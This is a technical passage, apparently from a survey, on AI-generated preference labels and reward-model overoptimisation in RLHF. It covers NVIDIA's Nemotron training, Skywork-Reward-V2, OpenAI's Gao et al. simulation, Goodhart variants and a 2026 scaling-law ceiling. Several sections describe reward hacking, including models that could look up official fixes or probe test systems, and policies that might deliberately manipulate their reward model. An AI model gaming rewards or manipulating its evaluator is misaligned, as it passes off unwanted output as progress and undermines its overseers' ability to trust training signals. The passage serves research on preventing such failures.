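$$a = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad b = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The loss for one pair, in the form NVIDIA used, is

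$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

The loss reaches zero when $a = b$. A reward gap of 0.2 sets a target of 55% and a gap of 2.8 sets a target of 94%, and training stops widening the policy's preference once it reaches the target. If $b$ is infinite, $\sigma(b)$ is 1 and the formula becomes the DPO loss, so DPO in effect treats every chosen answer as infinitely better than the rejected one. RPO's drawback is that it copies the size of the reward model's mistakes as well as their direction. If the reward model overrates a confident chosen answer by two points, the target gap is two points too wide.

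NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO with the 300,000-pair set. The table shows the model's scores during training on MT-Bench (multi-turn chat, which GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10), GSM8K (school maths) and IFEval (checkable instructions).

| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval, all instructions in a prompt met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.99 | 87.9% | 61.4% |
| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5% | 61.7% |
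| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 91.1% | 78.2% |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 92.3% | 79.9% |

The largest gain was on IFEval, which measures a skill for which a program could label the training pairs. Chat quality, where NVIDIA had to rely on the reward model, improved much less and fell by 0.09 in the last round, though a change that small may be noise. The table doesn't show how much of the effect came from the labels and how much came from RPO.

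Human annotators also compared the finished model with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. Nemotron won 28% of the comparisons, tied 47% and lost 25%. The annotators found 20% of its answers too long, and 26% of GPT-4's, so the reward model's labels hadn't made it unusually wordy.

### Why developers accept biased labels

At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 300,000 pairs would cost $390,000 from people and between $3,000 and $6,000 from a machine.

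Human labelling also has to be scheduled in advance, whereas a reward model can label new answers whenever the policy changes. In the six-week contract that Lambert describes, a team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week and expects to throw away much of the early data. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, especially for maths and coding, so a team can't simply postpone delivery until its model is ready. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used to train a final model.

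Labelling with a reward model replaces people's more random mistakes with systematic ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list NVIDIA's reward model among those tested on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers separately from their content. The model picked the better answer 71.4% of the time when the styles matched, but only 56.1% of the time when the worse answer had the more attractive style.

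One compromise is to send hard or sensitive cases to people and the routine bulk to AI, as *Synthetic Data*, the publisher Manning's overview of a chapter on the subject, suggests.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people check, machines multiply

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI built a much larger dataset around that kind of division. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking.

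In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. LLMs labelled a larger set, and the team trained a reward model on the LLM labels and tested it on the human ones. To target the model's weak spots, the team pulled up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for every pair it got wrong. For a pair it got right with confidence $p$, they pulled $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which gives one pair at 90% confidence and four at 60%. Several LLMs then labelled these new pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

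The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. It kept labels that matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage and used LLMs to re-examine the others. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, further filtered the data.

The resulting reward model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the improvement: in an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best.

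Most of the benefit depended on human input. In a test of a single round, human screening of the data raised the average score by 2.3 points, while LLM screening without human guidance raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Showing the LLMs similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided LLM screening.

The care annotators took mattered just as much. They added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. So cheap human labels may be poor value, and the labels worth paying for probably take longer than a simple price per pair suggests.

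When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on the 14 million rejected pairs and added the pairs back, the average rose again, to 88.6. This suggests that many public preference labels are reversed. But the team didn't have the budget to check the reversed pairs, and they acknowledge that filtering with LLMs and reward models introduces its own biases.

### Does a more accurate labeller train a better model?

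NVIDIA chose its labeller by its accuracy on RewardBench, which may not be a reliable guide to how well a model labels. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, their results on other tests didn't reliably improve.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) directly tested whether judges that agree more with a reference also train better policies. They used a 32-billion-parameter model as the reference for good creative writing and trained smaller judges on its labels. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges labelled new pairs for DPO, the verdict-only judges' labels produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge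 and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained on the reasoning judge's labels peaked at an Elo rating of 803 (a score based on head-to-head contests) and then fell to 501, while the policy trained on the verdict-only judge's labels peaked at 961.

The reasoning itself may not explain the result, because the two groups also differed in training method. The reference was another verdict-only model rather than a panel of readers, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. A score of 54% is still too low for a labeller, but this evidence makes a lead of a few points on a benchmark a poor reason to choose one labeller over another. A short training run with each would be a better test.

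### From stored pairs to live judges

By late 2025 NVIDIA had switched to a generative reward model as its labeller. It trained this reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a smaller chat model, starting from Qwen3 and using human preferences from HelpSteer3 and the public Arena website, along with synthetic safety data. The reward model compares two answers in writing, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. Training penalises it by the distance between each number and the reference label. NVIDIA cites several studies finding that generative reward models handle unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models do, which lowers the risk of reward hacking.

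NVIDIA also used the labels for this stage directly in reinforcement learning and stopped storing them in a dataset, where someone could have checked them. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each training step still needed 2,048 comparisons, which would cost roughly $2,700 if humans labelled them at $1.30 each.

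Later projects handled the comparisons differently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the data and much of the recipe but compared every pair of answers to get a cleaner signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared every answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. It also replaced the overall score with an average over a rubric, a list of criteria that the reward model scores one by one.

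NVIDIA has also moved much of the training to tasks whose results a computer can check. Nemotron 3 Nano trained on 121,000 maths problems, 22,000 coding problems and 135,000 science questions, among other tasks. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is the last of three reinforcement learning stages, after one on checkable tasks and one on software engineering. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which handles images and sound as well as text, NVIDIA labelled DPO pairs by whether the answer was correct, rather than with a reward model. When it launched Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026, NVIDIA said its public collection had 2 million reinforcement learning tasks.

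Reward models are still used where no program can check the answer, especially in ordinary conversation. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* describes sampling several chat answers from another company's model and having a generative reward model pick the best as a training example. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used RLHF to train a specialist "alignment teacher", then trained the final model to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on 20% of prompts in one stage and 30% in the next. The final model can pick up the reward model's biases from the teacher, even though no reward model scores its answers during these stages.

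Checkable rewards have loopholes too. When NVIDIA trained an Ultra specialist to fix software, it deleted the later history of each code repository so that the model couldn't look up the official fix, and blocked the commands that could download it. The tool-use training in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives a reward of $0.25c - 0.25$ when the model causes an unrequested side effect, where $c$ is the share of required criteria it met, so even a model that met all of them would get zero. An attempt to reach the system behind the test gets −0.25. These loopholes are easier to deal with than a reward model's bias toward style, because an engineer who spots one can write a rule against it.

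*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also reports that training on all tasks at once was less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages.

### What developers don't disclose

Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which is unusually open. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed the use of RLHF but, citing competition and safety, did not disclose how OpenAI built its datasets or trained the model. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

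NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the largest recent releases of human preferences. With Nemotron-4, NVIDIA also published the reward model and the code that generates the synthetic data. But it reports only totals for the two preference sets, not how many pairs were labelled using known answers, the LLM judge or the reward model.

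## OpenAI's 2022 simulation of reward-model overoptimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied how far a policy can move from its starting point before a reward model's errors outweigh its guidance. NVIDIA's benchmark scores don't measure this; they cover only how its model did after each stage of training. The OpenAI researchers used a gold reward model in place of human judges, and their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of how quality rises and then falls.

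### How optimisation magnifies errors

The reason lies in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the same one that DPO is built on. Written out with the constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that no policy does better. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

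$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice of $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

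The reward model's score is the sum of the answer's true quality and an error. The weight is therefore $e^{\text{quality}/\beta}$ times $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so a point of error raises an answer's probability as much as a point of quality. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At that setting, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its probability relative to an equally good, accurately scored answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For summaries they use $\beta = 0.5$, which lowers the factor to about 7.4.

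A factor of 22,000 can make very rare answers common enough to notice. Suppose the reference policy writes an odd answer once in a million attempts, and all its other answers have the same score. If the reward model overrates the odd answer by 1 point, the ideal policy writes it about 2% of the time. If the error is 2 points, the ideal policy writes it almost every time.

Opposite errors in a reward model also don't cancel out, although random mistakes in its training labels can. If a reward model overrates half of all answers by 1 point and underrates the other half by 1 point, its average error is zero, but the ideal policy still favours the overrated half by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million.

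Real training doesn't get this far. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy has written, so a one-in-a-million answer may never come up. PPO can still approach such answers gradually, because each update makes slightly overrated answers more common and the next round samples from the updated policy. Best-of-n is more strictly limited, because choosing the best of $n$ answers can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before.

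### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the same kinds of prompts and models as the InstructGPT project. Their gold reward model was that project's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

1. Train a starting policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, to imitate human-written answers.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the policy and have the gold model label 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always wins.
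3. Train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, and keep 10,000 to test them.
4. Optimise against one proxy with best-of-n or PPO, and track both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

The OpenAI researchers first tried assigning preference labels randomly, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model, but the results were noisier. They also trained two proxy reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance. To make scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to 0 and rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

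In step 2, the gold reward model labels the preference data. Its labels are correct by definition, so any shortfall in the gold score comes from the proxy reward model's failure to match the gold model.

### The two curves

In both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would fit the gold score, and found that it was simplest in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score was

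$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the proxy and its training data. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly quality improves at the start, and $b$ measures how strongly the errors reduce it.

For best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain is $d - 0.2d^2$. It peaks at 1.25 when $d = a/(2b) = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. It returns to zero at $d = a/b = 5$, or 25 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

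| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 36 | 6 | −1.20 |

The first nat brings 64% of the maximum gain, and stopping at 4 nats instead of at the peak of 6.25 gives up only 4% of it. Since a developer rarely knows exactly where the peak is, it makes sense to stop early.

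For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers sampled per prompt. In this example, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt, and a developer would have to sample about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. PPO is therefore much more likely to leave a policy worse than it began, because its KL divergence is not limited in this way.

The PPO curve falls more gently after its peak than the best-of-n curve. Whatever the constants, best-of-n has lost its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and PPO when it reaches about 7.4 times. The PPO formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but the closest alternative predicted later results less well.

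OpenAI's researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had, but they didn't test the PPO formula as strictly.

OpenAI's researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This makes their results harder to apply, because the proxy score is the only score a developer can monitor continuously in real training.

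*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. A developer who trains on stored preference pairs should therefore also expect quality to peak and then decline.

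### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. With PPO, $a$ was almost the same for every proxy, while $b$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. The gold score therefore rose almost as fast at first with a small proxy as with a large one, but the small proxy's errors began to dominate sooner. With best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

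Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

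Above the threshold, more data always helped, and larger proxies generally gained more from it. Surprisingly, larger proxies didn't need much less data to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues say this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to this experiment. They found no simple formula for the effect of data, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed one.

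Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs predicts how well it stands up to optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports a counterexample from five proxies trained on the same data, with only the random seed changed. The proxy with the highest loss didn't lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

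**Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors faster.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result is based on only two policies, and other evidence is mixed. In DPO-style training, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In other reinforcement learning tasks, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The size of the policy may therefore still matter.

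PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same improvement, and also to reach the same degree of overoptimisation. Best-of-$n$ picks from answers that the starting policy already writes, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Under PPO without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. A safe KL limit for one method therefore doesn't indicate a safe limit for the other.

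PPO and best-of-n look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better. The effect was much the same as stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, so it widened the gap between the two scores.

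The formula for the ideal policy suggests a reason. Among all policies at a given KL divergence, the exponentially weighted one has the highest proxy score. A penalty pushes training towards that policy, so the proxy score rises more per nat, but this includes gains from the reward model's errors. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but doesn't steer it towards better answers.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth in KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ to prevent overoptimisation, and this reduced performance considerably, as one would expect if the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

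### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart first stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the ways this can happen into four types, which Gao and colleagues use to interpret their curves.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A very high score is partly due to luck, so the true quality is usually lower than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but they are unlikely to be the best. In the simulation, this effect would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the beginning. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of $d$ and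 $a$ is 1. On Gao and colleagues' reading, the difference of 0.5 is the regressional effect.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. Within the training data, longer answers may always be better. A reward model that learns this rule will still reward extra length in answers far longer than those in its training data, where it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of the decline, and so the main contributor to the constant $b$. On that view, larger proxies have a smaller $b$ because they are more reliable on unfamiliar text.

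*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy can then add length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional effect in their data.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In RLHF, this would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Their policies were versions of GPT-3, so the warning applies to extending the curves to the much stronger models of 2026.

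The labels are useful, but the experiment doesn't test them. No run separates the effect of unfamiliar answers from that of noisy scores, and a curve with two constants would fit equally well whatever caused the decline. The main argument for the extremal explanation is that independent noise, the simplest alternative, can't produce a decline.

### Why independent noise can't make quality fall

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus a random error $Z$ that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Let both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best estimate of one from the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of $X$ and $X + Z$ is $\sigma^2$, because $Z$ is independent of $X$. So among answers with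 a proxy score of $c$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\, c$$

If quality and error have equal variance, answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the average is 1. More noise means less improvement for the same proxy score, but the average gold score is always a positive fraction of the proxy score, so a higher proxy score always means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds when the error isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

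The measured gold score does fall, so the errors can't be both normal and independent of quality.

Errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal one, can make optimisation fail even when they are independent. The highest-scoring answers are then those with enormous errors, and their quality hardly matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses such errors. If the errors have a heavier tail than quality does, quality can even fall as the score rises among the top-scoring answers.

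Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can't be relied on in this case. A policy could produce an answer with an extreme score $t$ with probability $c/t$, and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by about $c$ however large $t$ is. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would shrink towards zero as $t$ grows, because in a heavy-tailed distribution such answers weren't very rare to begin with. The proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount while the policy stays close to its starting point and its answers get no better.

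Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores of 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with the highest possible reward. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.02 points. Heavy tails therefore don't look like the most likely explanation, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible text and OpenAI's reward models may differ from these two.

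The remaining possibility is that the errors depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this explains the decline in OpenAI's simulation. The features that produce the largest errors may also make an answer worse. They add that having the errors average zero at every level of quality isn't enough to prevent such a decline.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 99% of answers have accurate scores, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are broken answers with a true quality of −1. Their scores are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 3, because the reward model was trained on few answers like them. The table gives the average true quality of the answers above each proxy score.

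| Lowest proxy score accepted | Share of broken answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 2.15 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 94% | −0.68 |

Selecting answers by score improves quality up to a score of 2. Beyond that, quality falls, and at 4 the selected answers are worse than a random sample. The reward model's scores are less certain on unfamiliar text, and the highest scores mostly belong to answers whose scores this uncertainty happened to raise. This happens without heavy tails, and without any average bias in the reward model for or against broken answers. It is close to the extremal effect that Gao and colleagues suspect. It also suggests that a spot check of ordinary answers would reveal very little, since only 1% of the policy's initial output is broken.

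### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation's main omission, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only seems to meet their wishes. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Optimising against a reward model trained on such labels would make the problem worse, even if the model reproduced the labels perfectly.

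The paper illustrates this gap with a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest, which is the correct solution and had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000, the proxy's top answer was a passage about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an account of how potholes let water through and damage vehicles. That answer had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model, which the experiment treats as the standard of truth, scored it above the correct solution.

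A single question is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues note that the trend is clear only in averages over many questions. But in a real project, a mistake like this would be the labeller's. The simulation would not penalise a proxy for copying it, but people would still get a worse answer.

The gold model and the proxies were also more alike than people and reward models are. All of them came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have scored some answers wrongly in the same way. The simulation would miss these shared errors because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. Gao and colleagues list such correlations among the reasons the simulation might not apply to real settings.

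The labels were also cleaner than human ones. When Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, they used a gold model of 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. The broad pattern was the same. But with clean labels, they found it hard to produce a decline in the gold score under best-of-n, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. The decline was easier to see after they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, a rate they chose to match typical disagreement between people. So random mistakes can bring on overoptimisation sooner, even though they introduce no particular bias into the reward model.

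Their PPO runs also give an example of what an overoptimised policy can produce. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model named the right one, then said several times that it was a major hub for airlines and a popular destination.

Gao and colleagues collected the labels once, before optimisation began. They derived a formula for repeated rounds of labelling but didn't run that experiment. Nearly all the results come from the InstructGPT setting, though the curves looked similar in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser.

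The simulation covers only half of the problem with reward-model annotation. Its curves show how a policy's score from the labelling model can fall when a developer optimises the policy against a second model trained on the labels. Quality as judged by humans could start to fall earlier, because a real labelling model makes mistakes, and a test that uses it as the judge would count it as an improvement when the policy learns them.

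## A 2026 scaling law: how far a fixed set of comparisons can go

OpenAI's 2022 simulation showed that a reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation, but it didn't produce a formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues at MIT proposed one in September 2026. Their formula gives an upper limit on how much a policy can improve with a given number of comparisons. The limit rises very slowly, and ten times as many comparisons may raise it by only a tenth. Whether reward-model annotation can raise the limit depends on whether machine labels count towards the number of comparisons.

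### Training as a choice among answers

The theory treats training as picking good answers from a large pool. Each answer $i$ has an unobserved true reward $R_i$. The rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A labeller compares $M$ pairs of answers. Then a prompt arrives, and each answer in the pool suits it with probability $p$. Given the labels and the list of suitable answers, the policy picks an answer from that list.

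The starting policy picks without any information about rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The gain, $\Delta$, is the amount by which the trained policy's average reward exceeds $\mu$. If the trained policy may move at most $K$ nats from the starting one, then

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

whatever reward model or training method the developer uses.

The constant $p$ describes how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If $p = 1$, every answer suits every prompt, so every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If $p = 0.001$, then 100,000 comparisons cover up to 200,000 answers, but only about 200 of those suit any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues call $p$ a stylised quantity and don't estimate it for real data.

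### Why the ceiling holds

The formula combines two separate limits, one from the data and one from the divergence budget. The limit from the data takes four steps.

1. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others brings an average gain of zero.
2. The policy therefore can't beat a perfectly informed chooser, who takes the best suitable answer among those in the comparisons, or a gain of zero if all of them are below average. Call this chooser's gain $G$.
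3. For any positive number $t$, $e^{tG}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the suitable answers in the comparisons. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average. Under a normal distribution each term averages $c = e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is at least 1. So
$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tG}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,c \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,c$$
4. The exponential function curves upwards, so $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[G]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tG}]$ (this is Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives
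$$\mathbb{E}[G] \;\le\; \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$
The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The limit set by the divergence budget follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. With $\beta = 1$, it implies that the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy.

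1. The starting policy's choice has nothing to do with rewards, so under that policy $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ averages at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer.
2. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$. Its average under the trained policy is $t\Delta$, so $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$.
3. Divide by $t$ and set $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

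Both limits apply at once, so the lower one is the ceiling. Neither proof requires correct labels, and the same ceiling holds when labellers make random mistakes.

### How slowly the ceiling rises

The table gives the ceiling for $\sigma = 1$, first when every comparison is relevant to every prompt, then when one answer in a thousand suits a prompt. The last column shows, for $p = 1$, the KL divergence above which the data, not the divergence budget, sets the limit.

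| Comparisons | Ceiling, $p = 1$ | Ceiling, $p = 0.001$ | KL divergence (nats), $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 1.48 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 2.47 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.26 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 3.90 | 14.5 |

With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 4.45 to 4.94, or about 11%. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a price of $1.30 a pair, so the extra 90,000 labels would cost $117,000. With $p = 0.001$, the same increase in comparisons raises the ceiling by 32%, because at 10,000 comparisons only about 20 of the compared answers suit a given prompt.

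Aouad and colleagues recommend that the divergence budget grow as $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can therefore increase by about 2.3 nats.

A developer may not be able to reach the ceiling. With error-free labels, 10,000 comparisons are enough to compare every pair among 141 answers and rank them all. The best of 141 answers is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, well below the ceiling of 4.45. Aouad and colleagues use this design to prove that the achievable gain has the same general form as the ceiling. When the data and the budget are both large, the ceiling is at most about 1.4 times the achievable gain.

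The formula also doesn't predict the fall in quality that OpenAI measured. Its ceiling stays level once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the labels, so optimising it harder doesn't lower the true reward on average, but this isn't guaranteed for a trained neural network.

### The experiment

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of OpenAI's simulation. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

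The training prompts were 1,000 opening messages from the Arena website, about a third of them on coding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 answers to each. The team split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, using each answer once, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, from 2 prompts (600 comparisons) to 1,000 prompts (300,000 comparisons).

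They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They ran best-of-n for $n$ up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$. This peak is the best result a developer could get by choosing the ideal $n$.

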